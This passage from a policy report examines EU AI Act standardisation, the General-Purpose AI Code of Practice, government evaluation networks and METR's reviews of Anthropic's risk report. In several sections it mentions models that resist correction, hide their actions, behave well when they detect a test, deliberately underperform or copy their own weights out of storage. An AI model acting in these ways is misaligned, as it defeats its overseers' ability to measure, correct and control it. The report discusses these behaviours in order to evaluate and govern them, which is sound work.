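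They added another set of images, labelled all the images by demographic group, and enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000. The new version reached these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All test images | 68.19 percent |
| Women | 69.78 percent |
| Men | 66.22 percent |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.61 percent |
| Blurred images | 54.89 percent |

The authors concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The assessment clearly helped them build a better system, but their verdict is less convincing. They passed the system on reliability because it exceeded a minimum accuracy of 60 percent, but didn't explain where that figure came from. With a minimum of 70 percent, the system would have failed. They also called a gap of 7.85 percentage points between ethnic groups acceptable without stating a limit.

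People over 70 were well below the 60 percent minimum. The authors accepted this because they had not found more suitable images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would have to be solved before any other use. This may be reasonable for an art installation, but it shows how much a verdict depends on the intended use.

The authors also counted a rise in average confidence to 78.7 percent as an improvement. If that average covers all the test images, the system was now overconfident, since it was right only 68 percent of the time. Calibration curves, which compare a system's stated confidence with how often it is right, would have exposed the problem, and Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require them.

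The assessment covered only two of the six aspects, leaving out safety and security, among others, for lack of time. No independent body checked it. It could not show that the system complied with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the Act's conformity assessment.

### General methods with thresholds for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards that would define families of tests, the evidence a provider must keep and how to report uncertainty. Separate "profiles" for sectors such as health care or rail transport would add thresholds and operating conditions. They argue that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

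In one example, a profile for clinical triage would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system finds) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). It would also state how common the disease is among the patients. For software that screens emergency calls, the share of calls that are life-threatening would matter in the same way. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent and 5 percent of calls are life-threatening, the software raises about two false alarms for every real emergency it finds. If half the calls are life-threatening, it raises one false alarm for every nine real emergencies it finds. A dispatcher might soon ignore the alarms in the first case but trust them in the second.

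Both sectors could still use the same basic tests, so laboratories would not need new tools for each one. Where nobody yet knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for harm. For example, the emergency software could start by advising dispatchers in one town before a whole country relied on it.

Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robustness. They would add a list of likely disturbances for each field and a shared collection of recommended tests, which the European standards bodies would maintain. Providers could propose new methods and report their experiences, so the collection could be updated without waiting for the next revision of a standard. Providers might recommend tests that their own products pass easily, so the standards bodies would have to screen the proposals, which would take experts and time.

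The main practical objection to both proposals is the number of documents. JTC 21 already had 35 standards under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements that are still clear enough to guide the choice of tests for a specific use, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. They consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular uses, and that under it a standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options.

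A safeguard could also go unchecked. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a health regulator and an AI regulator might each assume that the other was checking it. A sector committee would also have no clearer mandate than JTC 21 to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable. But if a health ministry set that limit, the committee could specify the number of calls and the decision rule needed to check whether a system meets it.

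Neither paper tests its proposal on a real standard, but the division of labour makes sense for products with a clear purpose. A standards body can also set numerical thresholds in a general standard, as China has done for generative AI, but a single threshold suits some uses better than others. Sector thresholds are hardest to apply to general-purpose AI models, because the same model may sort emergency calls and write advertisements.

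## Assessing the most capable general-purpose models without a formal standard

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, and companies build them into many kinds of product. A standard like prEN 18228 is awkward to apply to these models because it starts from a system's intended purpose. The provider of a large language model would have to list thousands of uses, including tutoring, tax advice and programming, and its customers would soon think of more.

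The provider also discovers many of the model's abilities only by testing it after training, because the model learns them from large amounts of text and code. Engineers who build software for emergency calls, by contrast, decide what it should do and then check whether it does. Suppose a company trains a model to help programmers and then finds that it can also break into computer networks. EN 18286 would require the company to verify that ability against a specification, but nobody wrote one for it.

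Tests of high-risk systems mostly look for errors, but some of the worst dangers of the most capable general-purpose models come from competence, such as giving a terrorist accurate help with a weapon. Another danger is loss of human control, for example if a model resists correction or hides what it is doing. Such a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to assess these risks and set criteria for them, but it contains no way to measure them.

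### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft. The evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not name any.

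The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with several rounds of comments from providers and civil society. The law firm AKD's paper *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those covered by Article 55.

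The experts who chaired the work on that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### From a list of risks to a decision on release

A provider that signs the chapter must assess four risks in every case:

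- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could come about. The company with the programming model might consider a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

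The provider then evaluates the model. The results must be sound within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The provider must also bring out the model's full abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. In doing so, the provider must try at least as hard as the attackers in its scenarios would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

Elicitation can change a result substantially. Suppose the company gives its model 100 hacking tasks in a simulated network. The version it plans to sell refuses 60 of them and solves 30 of the other 40, a score of 30 percent. A version without the training to refuse solves 75. The lower score partly reflects how often the model refuses, and a gang that found a way around the refusals could use the abilities that produced the higher one. For this reason, under the chapter, evaluation teams get access to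 the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The chapter also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Next, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm, using either numbers or a word such as "moderate". It then compares the risk with its acceptance criteria. For the four listed risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider also describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require.

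The company might set a tier at 80 percent of the hacking tasks and require much stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Its model solved 75 percent, but the company must add a safety margin for tests that don't bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The model would stay below the tier with a margin of 3 percentage points, but the company would have to treat it as having reached the tier with a margin of 10. The chapter doesn't set the tier or the size of the margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept, although they must fix the criteria in advance.

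If the provider does not find the risks acceptable, it must not proceed. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess the risks again.

### Outside evaluators and reports

The provider must normally have qualified external evaluators assess the model, in addition to testing it itself. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or be under its control. The chapter makes an exception for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. It makes another if the provider looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. In that case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

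After releasing a model, providers must give independent evaluators free access to it for further research, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

By the time of release, the provider must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see some of the evidence behind the scores. If the model is among the provider's most capable and has changed, the provider must update the report at least every six months. The provider publishes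 only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents match those in EN 18286, but the provider must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage.

All this is far more specific than Article 55, but words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" still leave much to judgement. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of just one of the chapter's ten commitments, on who in the company is responsible for risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist, but the chapter has no comparable one for deciding whether 80 percent is a sensible tier.

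### The legal weight of the code

Both the code and a cited standard are voluntary, but the code gives providers less legal protection.

| | Code of practice | Cited harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the drafting | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Committees of the European standards bodies |
| What the Commission does | Endorses the code | Requests the standard, reviews it and cites it |
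| Legal effect | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | The provider benefits from a presumption of conformity |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The provider | The authority that doubts conformity |

The European Commission confirms that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". If the AI Office thought the company's 80 percent tier was too high, the company would therefore have to defend the tier, even if it had followed the code, and the AI Office would not have to prove a breach first. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

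Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code until a harmonised standard exists, so the legislature expected that a standard might replace the code. As of May 2026, however, all ten areas in which the Commission had requested standards concerned high-risk systems, as did the standards being developed to support the Act. JTC 21's drafts on risk, accuracy and cybersecurity therefore do not provide the harmonised standard mentioned in Article 55. SC 42's unfinished series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI in general and is not specifically linked to Article 55. Signatories to the code may rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so a good test method from SC 42 could be useful to them even without citation.

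### Governments test the same models

Government institutes have begun to develop common methods outside the standards bodies. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES.

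Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the pilot, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They ran the pilot on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their procedures so that they could compare how differences in method affected the results, according to the network.

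Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a further exercise for February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Using several languages complicates both the testing and the grading. If an institute uses another AI model to grade the answers, the grading model might recognise a dangerous answer in English but miss the same answer in Swahili, which would make the tested model look safer in Swahili than it is.

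The July 2025 exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Government, 2025) describes tasks concerning leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU took part through the AI Office, one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). An agent's score depends on more than the model, since better tools or more time may let the same model finish a task it would otherwise abandon.

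The joint tests were meant to improve methods, so they did not lead to a common pass mark. The members agreed on some principles, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network's coordinator for 2026, listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check for faults such as broken tests, and report uncertainty. The members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test whole systems instead of models.

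### What the network recommends

In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on US guidance and is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

The document recommends that evaluators always mark answers with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise they will be comparing the graders as well as the models. The choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should keep them constant to test whether a particular prompt suits a particular model, but they may have to adapt the prompts to find the most that each model can do, because a bad prompt reveals little about a model's ability. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

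In the hacking test, two institutes could use different prompts and still produce comparable results if both put equal effort into getting the model's best performance and graded its work in the same way. An outsider could check both conditions from the institutes' records. Evaluators should also compare automatic grades with human judgement on a representative sample, and watch for models that were trained on the test questions.

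The NAAIMES document leaves out most of the kinds of test that matter for the code's four risks. It does not cover agents in depth, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can use it to measure a model's score on the hacking tasks reliably, but not to judge whether a score of 75 percent is too high. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members intend to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

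### An outside assessment without a pass mark

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues among other things that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was present across situations but still unknown.

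METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

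There is no agreed rule for deciding whether Anthropic passed. It passed if an outside expert's best guess that the risk is low is enough, but failed if a developer must also show that its methods would have detected a high risk. A similar problem arises when emergency-call software scores above the limit but part of its confidence interval falls below it. A laboratory can resolve that case by testing more calls, whereas more samples of the same kind would not help much with a general-purpose model if the model can recognise a test. An argument that the risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited also stops applying when a more capable model arrives.

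Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor points after its comments. A document review alone would not satisfy the code's requirement for external evaluation, because external evaluators have to test the model.

METR got much more access for its work on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it published in November. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take part of the reasoning on trust, although METR could tell them that evidence was missing and whether its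 findings depended on it.

A developer's written threshold can still leave room for dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, which it could do because it sets the threshold itself.

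### Is it too early for a standard?

The argument for waiting is that a standard could lock in immature methods. Hacking tasks that separate strong models from weak ones in January may be too easy to do so by December. EN 18286 took a year to get from enquiry to citation, and in that time a provider under the code might have had to update its risk report twice. Developers can also optimize for a fixed test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests.

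A bad test would do more harm if the Commission cited the standard containing it. If a cited standard had an outdated hacking test, a provider whose model passed could claim a presumption of conformity until the Commission noticed the problem and withdrew the citation. The code has less of this problem because it refers to the state of the art and leaves the provider to defend its choice of test.

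But waiting also has a drawback, because each developer sets its own test in the meantime. Suppose the first company and a rival each have a model that solves 75 percent of the hacking tasks. The rival requires stronger safeguards at 50 percent, and the first company requires them at 80 percent. The rival has to delay its release and spend money on safeguards, while the first company can go ahead if it uses a small enough safety margin. The rival's managers might then regret setting their threshold so low. Public criteria make the difference visible, but customers who only want a good programming assistant may not care.

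Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts part of both arguments. She expects controlling these risks will probably require shared technical standards and uniform enforcement across the industry, including internationally. But she thinks the basis for them is missing, because nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and companies' claims are too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, so that other companies could copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

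Developers may have good reason not to publish all their evidence. Anthropic's redactions show that a developer may regard the most useful evidence as a trade secret, and the details of a hacking test could help criminals. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold material such as datasets on weapons and cyberattacks.

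The risk of freezing methods is a good reason not to standardise particular test questions or capability limits yet, but a weak reason to leave everything else open. Standards bodies could now write rules requiring evaluators to report which version of the model they tested, how many attempts they allowed, which tools it had and what they could not examine. They could also set common terms for an outside evaluator's access and right to publish. These rules and terms would not go out of date with the next model. The AI Office could publish provisional capability tiers as guidance and revise them as soon as a test became too easy.

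## How the European standards are written and why they came late

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and it cited the first finished one in October 2026, about a year and a half after its original deadline. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Critics say that companies have too much influence in the committee that writes the standards, that outsiders cannot follow its work, and that people should not have to pay to read documents with legal effect.

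### From request to citation

Since 1985, the EU has usually limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to the European standards bodies. A 2012 regulation on standardisation now sets the procedure and determines how much outsiders can see or influence at each stage.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting member states and interest groups | Read the request |
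| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Apply to join through a national standards body |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies, which comment and vote | Read the draft and send comments |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Lobby the national body |
| Review and citation | The Commission | Ask for a copy once the Commission has cited the standard |
| Objection after citation | The Commission, if a member state or the European Parliament objects | Ask a government or a member of parliament to object |

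The standards bodies may refuse a request, but CEN and CENELEC accepted this one. The European Commission said in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials have followed the drafting in JTC 21. The officials have no vote, but they explain the AI Act to the experts and warn them about problems that would prevent citation.

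In its final review, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law without interpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 consists mostly of duties for the provider, so it fits this last criterion badly, but the Commission still cited it. The ban on arbitrary choices could be a bigger problem for prEN 18228, which lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

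If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission can keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Why JTC 21 missed its deadlines

The first deadline was April 2025, 23 months after the request. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request. It was late mainly because the Commission had allowed so little time.

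JTC 21 also began work before the law was final. The 2023 request referred to the proposed AI Act, and the final Act entered into force only in August 2024. A month later, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

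The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 through its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871), which aligned the request with the final Act. The Commission justified a new deadline by the novelty and technical complexity of the subject, but set it for 31 August, only ten weeks away. None of the standards could have met that date by the normal route, since even the quality management draft did not go out for enquiry until October.

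Under the 2025 request, JTC 21 could use international texts only if they were compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements, so it had to write much of the material itself. CEN and CENELEC describe participation in the committee as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, and more participants usually means more disagreements to settle. Neither the Commission nor the standards bodies have published an estimate of how much time this added.

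In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its enquiry had a positive result.

Skipping the vote saves time but may leave known faults in the published text. Suppose the enquiry on a data quality standard is positive, but a hospital points out that one of the tests does not work for rare diseases. JTC 21 would publish the standard and immediately start preparing a new edition to deal with the comment. Until that edition came out, only the Commission's review could stop the faulty test from gaining legal effect. EN 18286 still needed a formal vote because its draft failed the enquiry.

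### The postponement

In the summer of 2026, the rules for standalone high-risk systems were about to apply, but providers had no cited standard. The legislature adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules would have applied. The regulation postponed the rules for standalone systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products by a year, to August 2028.

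Late standards are only one of the reasons the European Union gives in the recitals. Member states were also slow to set up supervision and conformity assessment, and a company that needs a notified body for its biometric system cannot use one before its government designates it.

The regulation also creates more work for the standards bodies. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) obliges the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. A maker of AI-controlled lifts, for example, could then follow one set of standards for both laws. If the Commission made the request in early 2027 and the standards took the average six years to write, they would be ready in 2033, more than four years after the rules for such products apply.

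### What is ready

In October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline listed one standard as published and the others as still in development. In early December, the ten subjects in the Commission's request had the following status.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry over, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
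| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry over, publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Unfinished |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Unfinished, a new project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Unfinished, a new project since August 2026 |
| Data quality, logging, human oversight, conformity assessment | Several drafts | Unfinished |

If the forecasts are right, the standards on cybersecurity and risk management will miss the late 2026 target. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the risk management standard is due, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

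### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss its deadline, deliver something other than what it asked for, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements in question and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. Following common specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard.

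CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in August 2025, so the Commission could argue that it has since been free to adopt common specifications on subjects such as accuracy, for which no standard is close to finished. It appears not to have done so. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might publish guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

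The Commission's reluctance to use the fallback is understandable. Its officials would still have to do the hard part of the work, such as deciding how to test a hiring tool for robustness, with fewer engineers to ask. Companies might also prepare for the Commission's rules and then have to switch to a standard a year later. Guidance would be quicker, but a company that followed it would not get the presumption of conformity.

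The case for common specifications is stronger where the dispute is political, as with the limits on discrimination that Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to set. A standards committee has no mandate to make such decisions, however much time it has, while the Commission at least answers to the European Parliament.

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), points to an unresolved copyright question. Common specifications need to be freely accessible and compatible with international standards, but ISO and IEC own the copyright in the text of those standards. The brief also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

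The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. According to EUbusiness, the new regulation would set clearer deadlines, define when the Commission may use common specifications, and let companies rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the reasons for the reform. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards.

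### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies" and that the largest technology firms were overrepresented in JTC 21.

The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In that survey, more than half of the experts were independents or came from civil society, public authorities or universities.

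Both sides could be right, depending on who counts as independent. Suppose a committee has 100 experts, of whom 45 are company employees, 35 come from civil society, public authorities and universities, and 20 call themselves independent. Counting only employees, industry has 45 percent of the seats. If 12 of the independents are consultants with corporate clients, counting them as well raises the share to 57 percent.

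Outsiders cannot check which description fits JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings limits what participants may reveal about who else took part and whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants the experts' affiliations to be published and consultants to name their clients.

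A head count is also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and companies can pay staff to do it. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent other interests. The funding amounts are annual averages for all of these organisations' work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
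| SBS | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

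These roles are evidence against the claim that a few large companies control the committee, especially since a small-business group leads the working group responsible for three of the ten subjects. But the Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of skills. The October 2025 measures may have made this worse, because relying on a small group of already active experts favours those who had the resources to be active. CEN and CENELEC respond that they consulted the four organisations about the measures, and that each draft still goes to the full working group and then to public enquiry.

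The Commission also defends a strong role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for letting a company's engineers write a test for hidden text in a CV, but a weaker one for questions about fundamental rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed holding the standards committee to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because members could name their employers and keep their seats. The Commission's only response on publishing the standards groups' membership was that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's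 business model would need study.

### Who answers for the text

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2016 that their harmonised standards form part of EU law once the references are published. In the case, *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The contract depended on a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such standards. The Court held that it could, because they are part of EU law. One reason it gave for this conclusion was that the Commission subjects the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before publication.

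Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting must therefore meet the same standards of openness as lawmaking. The Commission had told the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the technical content. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 2025/1974/MIK on 26 September 2025 and asked the Commission how it could reconcile this position with the judgment.

In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for issuing the request, monitoring the work and checking the result. It said that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the wording of the standards, and that it had no power to interfere with the substance as long as the standards followed the correct procedure and met the requirements of the Act. It also pointed to improvements since 2016, such as new guidance for the officials who review standards, and to its decision to have its own staff, rather than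 outside consultants, review the AI standards.

The reply shows closer supervision than the group had alleged. However, the Commission mistakenly said that CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, when its 2025 request requires a report every three months.

Technical substance is also harder to separate from legal requirements in AI than in building materials. A committee can measure how much a stone swells without deciding any question of law, but if it lets a provider of hiring software choose its own limit for unequal error rates, that technical choice affects the right to equal treatment. The Commission can refuse to cite such a standard, but it has a reason to be lenient because a refusal would make companies wait even longer for one.

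The Ombudsman was less satisfied about transparency. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards. The Commission answered in August 2025 that it did not receive them directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials in its AI Office can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. EU rules on access to documents cover only documents that an institution holds, so officials can read papers on the platform that the public cannot obtain from the Commission.

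The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse access to such papers, because drafts have no legal effect before they are cited and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not yet decided whether the public interest could override secrecy for minutes and lists of participants.

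Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added several suggestions.

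The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions. Even if it does, they will come too late for the drafting of EN 18286 and for the enquiries on risk management and cybersecurity. They could still affect the other seven subjects and later editions.

### Who may read the standards, and at what price

Standards bodies sell their documents to fund their work. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the lower EU court agreed with it. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighs the reasons for withholding the standards.

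According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not call their copyright into question, while the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset" of the European system. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law site, noted that the Court left open whether the EU must publish the full text of every harmonised standard or only release it on request, and whether harmonised standards are still subject to copyright.

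For AI, the Commission applies the judgment to a standard only once it has been cited. On that view, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 free of charge since October 2026, but not the committee's working drafts. This is legally consistent but of little help to a small company that has to redesign its product before December 2027 and needs to know now what the later standards will require.

ISO and IEC brought their own case against the Commission in December 2024. Many European standards reproduce international ones, so a free European copy can replace a document that ISO or IEC sells worldwide. According to *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before releasing such texts, that it did not assess whether there is a public interest in disclosing international standards as opposed to harmonised ones, and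 that it ignored the possible damage to international relations. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

A judgment of 21 April 2026 in another case has probably weakened their second argument. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the EU's emission limits for filter cigarettes. A directive sets the limits but refers to ISO standards for the measurement methods. According to IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, the Court ruled that individuals must have free access to international standards that an EU directive refers to in this way. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and pointed out that the Court had again left copyright untouched.

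The rulings create a financial problem. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the 2024 judgment, predicts profound consequences for the European standards bodies because they depend on sales. If sales fall, they will need more public money or higher contributions from members and participants. Higher contributions would favour large companies and worsen the imbalance that Corporate Europe Observatory complains about.

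The Commission now accepts the principle of free access. According to a summary from the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, a Commission official said at a hearing in March 2026 that under the Court's rulings standards should be public, free and accessible. The reform proposed in October would create free repositories for standards that support EU law. If the Commission cited an identical copy of an ISO standard, the text would presumably have to go into such a repository. This gives ISO and IEC a commercial reason to resist the use of their standards in EU law. EN 18286 causes less conflict because the European bodies wrote most of it.

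## Voluntary guidance and state laws in the United States

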